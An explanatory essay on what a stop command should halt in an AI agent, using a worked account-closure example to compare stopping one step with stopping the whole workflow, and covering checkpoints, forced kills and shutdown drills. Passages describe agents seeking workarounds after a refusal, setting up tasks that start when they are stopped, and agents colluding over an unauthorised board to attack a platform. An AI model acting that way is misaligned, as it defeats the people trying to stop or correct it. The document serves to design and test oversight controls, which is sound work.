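# What a stop command should halt in an AI agent: one action or the whole planned workflow

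## What a stop command has to decide

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act through tools, which are programs that do things like search a database, send an email or move money. People give agents tasks that take many such actions, and sometimes want to stop the work partway through because the agent has gone wrong or they have changed their minds. Most agent software has a stop command, which may be a button, a keystroke or a function that a programmer can call. "Stop" can mean ending only the action in progress or also cancelling everything the agent would have done after it, so the software's designers have to choose which the command does.

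### From a request to an effect

A language model only writes text. It "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*. The program around the model, called the harness, carries out actions. It sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model replies with either an answer or one or more tool calls, each a request for the harness to perform one action. The harness runs the calls, adds the results to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. This loop repeats until the model replies without a tool call. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) uses the word "step" for one request to the model and the tool calls that follow from it. A run is one execution of a whole task. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, Bolin (2026) notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool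 calls before returning control to the user.

Ordinary code therefore sits between the model's text and the world, and a stop can act there whether or not the model complies. However, the person who wants to stop the agent doesn't always control that code. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic's servers run the calls, sometimes several in a row, before the customer's harness receives anything.

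A tool call's effects are the changes it makes outside the agent. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) counts an effect as executed at its commit point, the moment after which the tool alone can no longer take it back. For an email, that point is the handover for delivery, and for a payment, it is the request that captures the money. A stop command can prevent an effect only if it arrives before the commit point.

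Where a model decides what comes next, the plan may exist only as text, so a stop command may have no queue of remaining steps to empty. Some software does have such a queue, because a programmer has set the order of the tasks in code. Agent Client Protocol's *Agent Plan*, which covers how agents report plans to the programs that display them, defines a plan as a list of entries in plain language or a formatted document. The agent sends the complete plan at every update, replacing the old version, and entries may be added, removed or changed as the work proceeds. Codex has a tool for writing plans, update_plan. In docs.rs' *plan tool.rs*, source code that appears to derive from Codex, a programmer has noted that the function "doesn't do anything useful" beyond giving the model a structured way to write down its plan for other programs to show. Vaughan (2026), in *The update_plan Tool Goes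 Opt-In*, reports that the tool has been optional and off by default in Codex's pre-release versions since 31 August 2026.

A model does not always follow a written plan, either. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 recorded runs of a programming agent, with four language models and eight variants of the plan. The agent violated its plan in some runs, and reminding it of the plan at intervals could reduce the violations. These were coding tasks with plans that came from the instructions, and a model may follow a plan it writes for itself more or less closely.

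For these reasons, stopping a whole plan is easier than stopping one action and keeping the rest. To stop the plan, the harness stops sending requests to the model and shuts down anything already running. If it stops only one action, the model receives a message that the action did not happen and generates new remaining steps, which may include another way to perform the same action.

### An account half closed

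Suppose a company has an agent that closes customers' accounts. In step 1 it reads the account. In step 2 the model issues two calls at once, one to refund £120 and one to cancel the subscription. Step 3 emails the customer, and step 4 deletes the stored data. A clerk presses stop during step 2, while a helper agent started by the first agent is exporting a copy of the data for the customer. At that moment the subscription system has confirmed the cancellation, and the harness has sent the refund request to the payment provider but has not received a response.

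| Part of the work | Where it stands when the stop arrives |
|---|---|
| Reading the account | Done |
| Cancelling the subscription | Done |
| Refund of £120 | Unknown: request sent, no answer |
| Data export by the helper agent | Under way, the file's completeness unknown |
| Email to the customer | Not done |
| Deletion of the stored data | Not done |

The refund has passed its commit point, since the harness cannot call the request back, but nobody at the company knows whether any money has moved. The provider may have paid, or it may never have received the request. If the agent sends the request again, the customer may end up with £240, and if the clerk writes it off as cancelled, the books may be wrong by £120. Joshi recommends labelling a call that never started "not run" and one that a crash cut off midway "outcome unknown, check before repeating". The email and the deletion would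 get the first label and the refund the second. This distinction is hard to keep. After a crash, Joshi's own harness, a desktop program named Crewroom, marks calls that never started as unknown.

### Five questions in one word

The clerk has pressed one button, but someone must have decided beforehand how much it stops, how soon, what state the work is left in, who controls it next and what allows a restart.

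The scope of a stop is the set of present and future actions that the command covers. In the account example, it could be the refund call alone, all of step 2, or the whole workflow chain, which is every step planned for the run plus anything the agent has started for it, including the helper's export. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that other programs can embed and that lets the user choose whether to cancel a single tool call, a helper's background task, or a turn, which is all the work that follows one message. A narrow scope can be risky. If the clerk cancels only the export, the main agent may go on to step 4 and delete data that has no complete copy.

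A command's name doesn't settle its scope, even on equipment far simpler than an AI agent. tl-elliptec, a software library for controlling small motors, has a stop() command that skips the queue of ordinary commands to reach the motor immediately. It ends continuous motion but not a bounded move, such as a move to a given position, that the program has already sent. The motor continues to its target, and according to the library's documentation, there is no known way to prevent this. The command also returns no reply, so a programmer has to query the motor's status or position to learn the outcome. Someone who had used stop() only on continuous motion would have no reason to suspect any of this.

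How soon a stop takes effect depends on when it arrives during a step. The engine for coding agents in *Sema Code* (2026) distinguishes four moments: after the model's reply but before any tool runs, just before an individual tool runs, while a tool is running, and after all the tools have finished but before the next request to the model. In the first two cases, the engine can skip the pending calls. According to the comparison of frameworks in *Airlock* (2026), programmers who use OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, can cancel a run immediately or after the current round of work. Even with immediate cancellation, a running tool stops only at the next built-in point where it yields to other code, and a tool without such points runs to its end.

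The condition in which a stop leaves the work also matters. A stop between two actions that belong together can do harm by its timing alone, for example by leaving a customer with neither a subscription nor a refund. The European Union's AI Act, which *The Law of Stop* (2026) discusses alongside other legal instruments, asks for a stop procedure that lets a system "come to a halt in a safe state". A safe state is a condition in which the work can stay without causing further harm. Reaching one may require further action because, as *The Law of Stop* also points out, no interruption at any point in the system undoes effects that the agent has already produced outside its own environment. A cancelled subscription stays cancelled until somebody reinstates it. A new action that offsets an earlier one that can't be erased is called a compensation.

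Control need not pass to a person after a stop. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) describes a coding agent whose user interrupts to tell it to keep an existing programming interface and change only the code behind it. The old execution loses its authority, meaning that nothing it still produces may reach the user or alter the application, and a new execution continues from whatever remains valid. The clerk could similarly correct the agent's work without taking it over, by telling the agent to leave the refund out. That would be an override, in which a human decision replaces the agent's. In a takeover, the clerk controls the task itself and has to finish or reverse the closure by hand, and so needs to know that the refund is still in doubt.

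*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, counts it as a failure when an agent resumes without clearance after an explicit stop. The agent may save a checkpoint from which the work can continue, summarise the interruption and ask for confirmation. The software around the model can also restart the work. Joshi's catalogue includes a fault, based on weaker evidence than most of its entries, in which a crash-recovery marker remains after a deliberate stop, so the program continues the work that the person ended the next time it starts.

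### Asking and forcing

Whatever its scope, a cooperative stop works only when the running code or model notices the request and ends itself. Microsoft's *Cancellation in Managed Threads* describes a common form for ordinary programs, in which the caller hands each operation a token, later signals through the token that the work should end, and relies on every recipient to respond promptly. The recipient can also be the model. In one experiment in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), an agent is checking the health of a server, and after its first or second command the researchers append a halt notice to the command's output. The model reads the notice along with the server's figures, and whether another command follows depends on the model.

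A forced stop comes from outside and needs no cooperation, as when the operating system kills a process. It is a stronger guarantee that the computation will end, but it can leave data in a bad state. Microsoft (2009) advised strongly against forced techniques in program code, because the target gets no warning and may leave shared data partly updated. Java once had a command that forcibly stopped a thread, one of several strands of work inside a program. The command released every lock that the thread held, so other threads could carry on with data that the stopped one had left half changed, with no warning that anything was wrong. OpenJDK's *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024) gives this as the reason Java no longer allows the command.

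A further difficulty with agents is that killing the harness does not stop a refund request that has already been sent. The harness may also report that a command has stopped while it is still running. In all three of Joshi's trials, interrupting a 30-second command in Crewroom with Ctrl-C made the harness immediately return "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its side effect.

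For this purpose, a halt is deterministic if its guaranteed result depends neither on the model's choices nor on the order in which events arrive. A message asking the model to stop cannot meet that standard by itself. Khan, who tested the stop commands of agent frameworks, left language models out of the main measurements because they would only add nondeterminism. Timing effects are harder to exclude, because tools, retries and helper agents are all still running when a stop arrives. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs for a reason that was never found, and the catalogue recommends repeating the most delicate cases thirty times.

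Determinism of this kind does not promise the same outcome every time. The refund may go through on one occasion and fail on another. What stays fixed is a rule, and the wording of the rule matters. Joshi's is that once the harness has accepted a stop, no tool starts and no new request goes to the model. Khan's is that once the caller has observed the stop, no further effect of the run lands, with the commit point as the moment that counts. The refund in the example breaks neither, because its request left before the clerk pressed the button. Had the refund tool started but not yet sent the request, Joshi's rule as worded would let it continue and Khan's would not. (The halting problem of computability theory is a different matter: it asks whether a program will end by itself.)

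Designers have four main options for a stop command. They can stop one step, which ends the current action but keeps the rest of the plan open to correction. They can stop the whole chain, which cancels everything planned for the run and ends its helper agents. They can stop in a safe state, which lets the agent do only what is needed to reach a point where the work can be left without harm. Or they can enforce the stop where actions take effect, using a gate outside the agent that must approve each action before it takes effect and blocks any further actions from a stopped run.

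## The case for stopping one step and keeping the plan

People who interrupt an agent often want it to continue the same task in a slightly different way. If the only stop command ends the whole run, they lose the rest of the plan even when making a small correction, and they have to explain the task again and work out how far the agent had got. Someone who expects this may let a doubtful action pass because everything else looks fine. A stop that ends one action and leaves the plan open to change is less disruptive, so people can use it early.

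Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used one of the company's own models to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions of its coding agent, Claude Code, by reason. In 32% of them the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 5% the user was changing the requirements. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had received enough help to go on alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally. These figures only partly support stopping one step and keeping the plan. Preventing harm isn't among the common reasons, but corrections and changed requirements add up to only 37%, and in 14% of cases the user wanted to go on without the agent, at least for a while.

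Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns, and beginners about 5%. Experienced users also let the agent act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Anthropic takes this to mean that people stop checking each action and step in when something needs redirecting. If so, interruptions are replacing approval prompts as a check on the agent, and it matters more that they don't discard much work. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so there is usually little work to lose, but the longest 0.1% ran for over 45 minutes by January 2026.

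Programmers can usually undo changes to code, though. Across Anthropic's wider traffic, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The company's example is emailing a customer, which is step 3 of the account closure.

An international consensus on AI safety, drawn up by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, includes interruptibility among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under this principle, developers should let people redirect an agent partway through a workflow without ending the whole workflow. The principle also covers a range of responses, from slowing the agent down to terminating it, so redirection isn't always the preferred response. It also calls for controls that the agent cannot tamper with.

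The security company Check Point goes further and calls the kill switch a last resort, the Finnish trade publication ETN reported in November 2026. The company says software must immediately stop an agent that an attacker has hijacked, but that it is much more common for an agent to pursue its task too single-mindedly. Shutting down an overly single-minded agent also ends useful work, such as a half-finished software migration, and users may start to evade security controls that interrupt them too readily. Check Point therefore recommends "agentic steering", in which software compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous actions and offers a safe alternative.

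The security vendor Check Point reported that, in its own research tests, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as with no security at all. The tests compared two ways of handling a single action, so they don't show that steering an agent is better than ending its run.

### Refusal, pause and correction

"Stopping one step" can refer to three different designs. In a refusal, the harness blocks one tool call and returns a denial to the model instead of a result, without halting the agent. Claude Code's default settings ask the user to approve each action, so the user can refuse one. Software can also refuse actions based on a written policy. Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026) describes a product that checks the actions of agents such as Codex and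 Claude on employees' computers before they execute. It returns each decision to the agent, with an explanation or an alternative if an administrator has supplied one.

In a pause, the harness lets the current step finish, starts no new steps, and saves the plan. Nobody has rejected the plan or any step in it, and the agent may later continue exactly as it would have without the pause.

A correction interrupts the step in progress and gives the model a new instruction. Claude Code users can do this, and *Serving a Revisable World* describes the same design.

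Suppose the clerk closing the customer's account presses stop because the refund should have been £90, not £120. The request has already gone to the payment provider, so it is too late to refuse it. If the harness had required approval before sending the request, the clerk could have declined it and given the right figure, and the model could have proposed a £90 refund. The subscription, which the model requested to cancel in the same step, would have ended either way.

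With a pause, the harness waits for the provider's answer. If the provider confirms the payment, the clerk knows that the subscription is cancelled, the refund was £30 too large and two steps remain, and can decide what to do about the £30 before the email goes out. If the provider never answers, the step ends only when a time limit expires, and the clerk still doesn't know whether the refund was paid.

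A correction is faster but easier to get wrong. The harness stops waiting, marks the refund's outcome as unknown and passes on the message that the amount should be £90. If the model then issues a £90 refund and the earlier £120 request has gone through, the customer receives £210. The harness should therefore make the model check with the provider before sending more money.

Under any of these designs, the stop command may not reach the helper agent that is exporting the data. That may be desirable here, because the export has to finish before step 4 deletes the originals.

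### From checkpoint to resumption

To continue after a pause, the harness needs a checkpoint, a saved record of the run that it can restart from. Apache Burr's *Human in the Loop* documents how to pause and resume a run this way in a framework where programmers write a task as a graph of actions. In its simplest example, an agent drafts a thank-you note and a person approves it.

The programmer tells Burr to halt before the action that needs the person's input. Burr runs the earlier actions, then stops and returns the name of the waiting action and the state, which includes the draft. A web application can save this state under an identifier and shut down. When the person answers, seconds or days later, the application loads the state and starts a new run at the waiting action, with the answer as its input. In a longer example, the person using an email-writing assistant can type comments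 on a draft or leave the field empty to accept it.

The programmer chooses Burr's halting points in advance, so they are not a stop button. A user might also miss that resuming runs whichever action is waiting, because a run always carries out at least one action before it checks whether to halt. A careful application would show the user that action first, and Burr has a function for looking it up without running it.

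useworkflow.dev's *Stop Workflow* covers the case where someone presses a button at an arbitrary moment. The button sends a signal that names the run, the signal sets a flag, and the workflow checks the flag before each of the agent's steps. Once it finds the flag set, it leaves the loop and returns the conversation so far, the reason for the stop and the number of completed steps. The documentation presents this as a way to cancel a run gracefully. To turn it into a pause, a programmer would have to save the conversation and write the code that continues from it.

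The checkpoint must contain different things depending on when the interruption comes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists the requirements for seven points in an agent's loop, from forming a plan to sealing the audit record. Just before an action commits, the software needs the full content of the call, a checkpoint from before the action and an idempotency token, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request. If the refund carried such a token and the payment provider honoured it, the harness could send the same £120 request again without paying twice. The token would not prevent a second payment if the harness sent a new request for £90. Going back to the checkpoint before step 2 would not reinstate the subscription either.

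### Six kinds of interruption

Tallam proposes a layer of control software for companies that run agents on their own business systems. Ordinary authorisation software either allows or blocks each request. Tallam argues that this is too crude for agents, which become useless if blocked indiscriminately and unsafe if allowed to do anything. The control layer can therefore apply any of six "interruption primitives" at each of seven points.

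| Primitive | What it does | Possible use in the account closure |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the agent until a set condition holds or a time limit runs out, then resumes | Hold the refund while software rechecks the agent's permissions |
| Escalate | Sends the decision to a person, a more authorised agent or another workflow, and waits for the answer | Ask a supervisor about the refund |
| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with fewer permissions | Withdraw access to the deletion tool |
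| Modify | Rewrites a proposed action before it takes effect, and the agent continues with the new version | Change £120 to £90 |
| Defer | Lets the agent proceed only once a condition holds, and decides again if a deadline passes | Delay the deletion until the export is complete |
| Rollback | Returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and runs compensations for effects that have already happened | Reinstate the subscription |

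Software can combine the six. For example, a supervisor who receives an escalation could reply by narrowing the agent's permissions. Tallam claims that the six cover every decision such a layer needs to make, but acknowledges that the argument is not a formal proof.

None of the six interruptions simply ends a run, so a designer would have to build a full stop from them, perhaps with a narrowing that removes every permission. Pause is also a poor substitute for a person's stop, because the agent resumes when the time limit runs out even if nobody has dealt with the problem. Tallam has tested the core of the decision software, which takes a few microseconds per decision, but has not yet run the full system with live agents. It is therefore unknown how much useful work the six interruptions would save compared with plain blocking.

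### Another route to the same result

After a refusal, an agent may look for another way to reach the same goal. The clerk might refuse the £120 refund and then find that the agent has added £120 of credit to the customer's account. David Cottingham, chief product officer at Airlock Digital, says in a company announcement reported by Help Net Security that blocked agents evaluate alternatives and keep working towards their objective, however risky the approach. The company responds by sending an explanation with the refusal.

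Independent research gives that answer some support. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents software that checks every proposed tool call against a formal policy, and tests it with five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the software and none with it. When the software returned the violated rule and a hint, the agents repeated blocked calls less often than after a bare denial, and four of the five models completed more tasks. But an agent that stops repeating a blocked call may have dropped the idea or found a permitted tool that does the same thing, and the count of forbidden calls misses any workaround the policy doesn't forbid. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and a more capable model might be better at finding workarounds.

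A stronger reply is to forbid the result rather than the tool call. In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) track how data moves through the agent and its harness and check those movements against policies. A rule about where customer data may go can then apply whichever tool the agent picks. None of the attacks in the AgentDyn benchmark succeeded, and the agent completed more tasks than it did with no defence.

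That works for rules written beforehand. A clerk who refuses one refund has not written a rule, and the harness cannot determine whether the clerk objected to the amount, the payment method or any payment at all. It could ask for a reason or leave the interpretation to the model. The framework in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) leaves it to the model. When its guardrail flags a call, the framework asks the model either to make no call or to propose a revised one, which the guardrail then checks. If that check misses that the revised call resembles the one the clerk refused, the agent can continue with the wrong course of action. A hijacked agent may also not respond to an explanation, so even Check Point wants software to stop it at once.

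### Steps that depend on the missing one

The remaining steps may depend on the refused action having succeeded. If the clerk refuses the refund and the agent keeps to its original plan, it may tell the customer in step 3 that £120 is on its way. In step 4 it then deletes the data that someone would need to correct the mistake.

If a model writes the plan as it goes, the refusal becomes part of the conversation and the model can adjust the email. It probably will in a case this obvious, but nothing forces it to. If a programmer has fixed the order of steps in code, the program can handle the refusal only if someone has written a branch for it. Burr's thank-you example has such a branch. If the person doesn't approve the draft, the final action returns nothing instead of the note.

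The harness can also enforce dependencies between steps. *MENTOR* (2026) describes software that blocks a call if a required earlier action is missing, then sends the agent the relevant passage of its manual and a suggested call. The software also keeps the agent from finishing while any duty remains open, up to a limit on the number of calls. A rule that the closing email requires a confirmed refund would prevent the false message to the customer. However, a second language model has to translate the task description and the tools' free-text output into events the rules can use, and a mistranslation could still let the email go out.

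Rules about open duties can also work against the person. If the manual lists the refund as a duty and the clerk refuses it, the software may keep prompting the agent to pay. The clerk's refusal therefore has to cancel both the duty and the call.

### Waiting for a step to end

A pause at the next step boundary takes effect only when the current step ends. In the design documented by useworkflow.dev, the workflow checks the stop flag only before a step, so a tool that has just begun an hour-long export will finish it. The harness may have accepted the stop immediately, but the person watching still sees the agent working.

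Steps are often short, as the length of Claude Code's turns suggests, and programmers can divide long jobs into smaller actions with a boundary after each one. That helps with an export, which can run a thousand records at a time, but not with a single slow request to another company's server.

The delay does the most damage when the running action is the one the person wants to prevent. If the refund request has already been sent, waiting is useful because the response will show what happened. If the refund tool is still preparing the request, waiting lets the payment through. A harness could let calls past their commit point finish before pausing and cancel those that haven't reached it, but only if the tool reports whether it has passed that point. Even then, a pause protects the customer only if it also holds back other calls from the same step, which might otherwise take effect while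 the harness waits for the clerk.

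## The case for stopping the whole chain

Stopping one step works when the person can say which step is wrong. But suppose the clerk instead presses stop during step 2 because two customers share a name and the agent is closing the wrong one's account. The refund is the correct amount for that account, and the planned email is accurate. Every action would be proper if this customer had asked to leave, so refusing or correcting only one of them lets the rest of the mistake go ahead.

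Checks on single actions can miss this kind of fault. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uploads a message to a shared package service. The agent may have permission to upload it, but the message opens a channel between agents that are supposed to work separately.

The operator also has little time to look for the faulty step. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, divides an intervention into detecting the problem, deciding what to do, delivering the command and confirming its effect. All four steps must be finished before the harm occurs, and searching through hundreds of tool calls uses up some of that time. The piece also describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. After noticing unusual data transfers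 on 28 July, the institute terminated the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It could do this without knowing which action had caused the transfers. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access in these tests, and it found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's figures on interruptions don't make clear how often ordinary users are in this position. Users who stopped an agent for being slow, stuck or doing too much seem to have been unhappy with the whole run. But the larger group who supplied context or a correction presumably knew what they wanted changed.

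An agent that keeps its goal can plan again, which is another reason to end the run. As Lu points out, ordinary software that fails a test doesn't redesign its strategy halfway through, but an agent can try another tool, delegate the work or find an unexpected route. Lu is writing about evaluations, where the harness often states the desired outcome and leaves the method open, but people give office agents tasks in much the same form. Joshi recommends that a refusal message identify who refused and, for hard rules, forbid workarounds, but concedes that such text can only discourage them. If the harness ends the run, it sends the model no further requests, so the model has no chance to look for a workaround.

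### What belongs to the chain

The whole chain is everything that can still have an effect on the run's behalf after the stop. Steps that exist only in the model's plan don't need separate treatment, because they end when the harness stops sending requests. The rest can take eight forms. The examples below assume that the agent closing the account has also set up a few things for later.

| Part of the chain | What it is | In the account closure |
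|---|---|---|
| Running calls | Tool calls that have started and not finished | The refund request, still without an answer |
| Queued calls | Calls the model has asked for and the harness has not started | The helper's request to read the next thousand records |
| Retries | Repeats that software will make if a call fails | A second refund request, due after a minute of silence |
| Timers | Instructions to run code at a set time or after an event | A job that closes the customer's login at midnight |
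| Background processes | Programs that keep running after the call that started them has returned | The program that writes the export file |
| Helper agents | Agents started for part of the task, with everything they have started | The helper in charge of the export |
| Open approval requests | Questions to a person that will release an action when answered | "May the export include payment details?" on a supervisor's screen |
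| Scheduled later turns | Messages that will wake the agent and give it more work | A reminder tomorrow to check that the refund arrived |

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use "carrier" for any object that can preserve, pass on or exercise the authority behind a task. Their list includes most of these forms and adds some that aren't work, such as credentials the agent has given to another program. A password or access key does nothing by itself, but a program that holds one can continue after the agent has gone.

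Joshi's catalogue draws the boundary more narrowly, saying that a stop should kill the current turn's processes but spare background work from earlier turns. That suits a chat in which someone has several unrelated jobs running, but not a task that spans many turns, because some harnesses end a turn while a command is still running and start a new turn when it finishes. An export that began ten minutes ago may then belong to an earlier turn and survive a stop that was meant to end it. For a task like the account closure, the stop has to cover everything in the same run, whichever turn started it.

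### How a stop travels down a tree

To cancel all this work, the harness first has to find it. In most programming languages, a program can start a task in the background and carry on, with nothing linking the two. In *Notes on structured concurrency*, Nathaniel J. Smith compares this to the old goto command, which let a program jump to almost any line and which later languages dropped or restricted. Someone who calls a function has to read all the code it runs to know whether it has left a task running.

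Structured concurrency is the rule that a task may not outlive the task that started it. *Structured concurrency & Go*, a post on a programming blog, credits the term to Martin Sustrik, the creator of the messaging software ZeroMQ. In Trio, Smith's library for the Python language, a parent task must open a block of code called a "nursery" before it can start any children, and it can't leave the block until every child has ended. The tasks therefore form a tree, and a cancellation at any point in the tree can reach every task below it.

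A cancelled task keeps running until its next checkpoint, a place in the code where Trio can interrupt it, and then runs its cleanup code, for example to close a file. The nursery waits for this to finish, so once the task at the top has ended, the programmer knows that no task below it is still running.

In the account closure, the run is at the top of the tree. Its children are the two calls of step 2 and the helper agent, and the program that writes the export file is a child of the helper. The clerk's stop goes to the run first. Smith's design also lets a task outlive the code that launched it if the task belongs to a nursery higher in the tree. If the export belonged to the run's nursery instead of step 2's, it could continue into step 3 but would still end with the run.

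A harness can't rely on this design alone. Trio never ends a task without letting it clean up, so a task that never reaches a checkpoint keeps the whole tree from finishing. In the mailing-list discussion *New blog post*, Smith (2018) showed that a programmer can set a deadline on the nursery to cancel any tasks still running after a time limit. This cancellation is still cooperative, so a harness needs another limit after which it stops any remaining tasks by force.

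The tree also covers only the program that maintains it. A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, has a command to cancel one task but none to cancel them all, according to the comparison in *Airlock*. The operator has to list the tasks and cancel each one, and any cancellation may fail. Under MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools, the receiver may ignore a cancellation.

### Six steps in order

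A harness that keeps a record of the tree can stop the whole chain as follows:

1. Mark the run as stopped, in storage that survives a crash.
2. Refuse new work. From now on the harness starts no tool or helper for the run, sends the model no request and withdraws open approval requests.
3. Signal every descendant to end, and delete queued calls, retries, timers and scheduled turns.
4. Wait for a fixed time, perhaps ten seconds, so that running code can clean up and late answers can arrive.
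5. Kill whatever is still running, and revoke the credentials that the run was using.
6. Check what remains, and report it to the person who pressed stop.

Refusing new work before sending the signals prevents several faults. In the reverse order, a helper could start another process after the harness had gone through its list. Retry software might also treat a cancelled call as a failed one and repeat it. A Trio nursery raises an error for new tasks only once its block has ended, but a harness has to refuse them from the moment of the stop. Joshi compares two ways to enforce the refusal. Checking for a stop once per step adds little overhead but can let a tool start after the stop, while checking before every tool start and every request prevents this but requires more checks.

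The third step can also trigger a task, because an agent may have set up a program to start one if the agent stops sending it a regular signal. Lu says the shutdown controller must disable any such task before ending the agent. If the agent provides a service that has to continue, a trusted replacement must take over first. To do either, the controller needs records of everything each agent has started or delegated, kept where the agents can't alter them.

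The signals in the third step are cooperative. Only the kill in the fifth step is forced, and it works on processes the harness can reach. In the agent frameworks that *Airlock* compares, killing a process is the only forced way to stop work that has already begun.

The final report needs more than an acknowledgement from each part of the system. Zhu and Wang describe a case in which the controller receives a successful cancellation response, revokes the agent's access token and sees the local process exit. All three observations are correct, but a queue has already accepted a message from the agent, and a worker elsewhere can still act on it. Their protocol therefore allows three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the system has accounted for every registered path by which the old authority could cause an effect, and "not quiescent" means that something is known to be live. "Indeterminate"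 means that evidence is missing, and a timeout never turns it into a success.

In Zhu and Wang's tests, which used no real outside services, an effect scheduled before the stop still went through in two runs that only sent cancellations and in one that only retired the old authority. It did not go through in two runs that also used a fence, which blocks a stopped run's later effects at the point where they would happen. Khan notes that even an agent that accepts being stopped can let a parallel call's effect through if the software coordinating the calls has no such barrier.

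In the account closure, the harness marks the run as stopped and withdraws the question about payment details. If a supervisor clicks "allow" a second later, the harness refuses. It deletes the second refund request, the midnight job and tomorrow's reminder. The helper exits on the stop signal, but the program writing the export file keeps running, so the harness kills it after ten seconds. The payment provider has still not answered. The clerk then reads that the subscription is cancelled, the refund is unknown, the export file is incomplete, nobody has emailed the customer and the data is intact. The overall verdict must be "indeterminate" because the £120 may still be paid. The deleted reminder was the only check that would have resolved this, so the report should include an instruction for the clerk to ask the provider.

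### A stop card and its trial

Joshi's catalogue contains a card for each of 30 decisions that a harness designer makes, and one of them is titled "A stop that is true everywhere". It sets five conditions, which Joshi calls invariants. Three of them carry the tag "Tested", meaning that a test or live check existed in Joshi's harness, Crewroom, and had passed when the author recorded the evidence:

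- After the harness accepts a stop, no tool starts and no request goes to the model.
- The harness withdraws every open approval request of the turn.
- The chat's helper agents stop and report who stopped them.

The other two are "Open", because Joshi found them false in Crewroom and had not fixed them:

- The model later hears only what is true about the stop.
- The program exits with its stated code, after running the tasks reserved for the end of a session.

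The open conditions showed up in the trial where Crewroom reported an interrupted command as aborted, although the command still took effect. Joshi ran Crewroom in a mode that takes one task and then exits, with a script in place of a real model, and typed Ctrl-C four seconds into the 30-second command. In all three runs, Crewroom reported the abort, waited for the command to end, and exited after about 30 seconds with the code for success.

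No new request followed the stop, so the trial was consistent with the first condition, but the effect still occurred. The card's suggested test includes checking that no child process is alive after a stop, but none of the five conditions requires this. The card lists killing running tools only as an option, with the drawback that partial work is lost. A stop button could therefore meet all five conditions and still let the current command finish.

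Killing Crewroom itself was a cruder stop, but it worked better. When Joshi did this four seconds into a 30-second command, the command also stopped in all 3 runs. In 15 of 88 runs in the same mode, however, processes started by tools were still running one second after the harness had exited. Joshi did not measure how much longer they ran.

Joshi built the private software being tested and wrote the checklist and scoring rule. No second person scored the results, and the test scripts are unpublished. The "Tested" tags therefore deserve caution. The failure is easier to believe, since a builder has little motive to invent one, but it concerns only one program in one mode. One person's Crewroom logs show 320 completed turns and 40 that the person stopped, so a faulty stop would matter in everyday use.

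### Drills for teams of agents

The Crewroom trial needed only one command and a keystroke. In a team of agents, work can continue in many more places after a stop command. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that organisations run a "stand-down drill" before giving agents access to any system. The organisation tells the agents to stand down, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer reach its systems. Checking only for activity would miss an idle agent that still has a working key.

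The article calls for testing agents as a team and cites an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. During internal cyber-security tests, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says that these were research systems with reduced safeguards. The incident shows that agents can form connections nobody planned. A tree of tasks wouldn't contain those connections, because an agent that gets its instructions from a message board isn't a descendant of the agent that wrote them. The incident doesn't show that a stop command would have failed, since the agents weren't resisting one.

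Eurasia Review asks for similar demonstrations from defence contractors. An operator would withdraw permission halfway through a task, and evaluators would check whether dependent processes also stop and whether records outside the AI's control confirm it. Evaluators would also time the withdrawal across the whole deployment, without letting an average hide the occasional delay that is too long. They would repeat the assessment whenever the model, tools, permissions or pattern of delegation change.

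A drill for the account-closing agent could begin with a stop just after the refund request goes out, while the helper is exporting. The testers would check the records of the payment provider, the subscription system and the mail server immediately, then again the next morning, when any forgotten timer would have gone off. Passing would show that the chain stopped in the situations the testers thought of. The drill can still fail on another day if events happen in a different order, so the testers should repeat it.

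### Half-done work and innocent tasks

In the account closure, a wide stop prevents the deletion of data that someone will need to repair the account. It also leaves the customer with no subscription and an uncertain refund, and a common objection to wide stops is that they leave work half done. But the subscription had already ended when the clerk pressed stop, and a narrow stop wouldn't bring it back. The section on the case for a safe state covers how the software should leave the work in good order before it halts.

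The objection that a wide stop also ends legitimate tasks is harder to answer. Suppose the export helper is also preparing a file for a second customer, at another clerk's request. Killing the helper ends both exports. Zhu and Wang regard it as an error to end everything below the stopped task indiscriminately. But leaving the helper running isn't safe either, because it could use the second export as cover to continue the first. They propose recording which authorisations each piece of work depends on. After a stop, the helper may continue only if it switches to an authorisation that is sufficient by itself and does not depend on the stopped run. It could then finish the second customer's file but would no longer be authorised to work on the first.

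Stopping the whole chain takes careful record-keeping. Lu accepts that a coordinated shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks if the records are incomplete. The number of unrelated tasks it stops therefore depends largely on how well the software recorded who started each task, and a company can improve that record-keeping before anyone issues a stop command.

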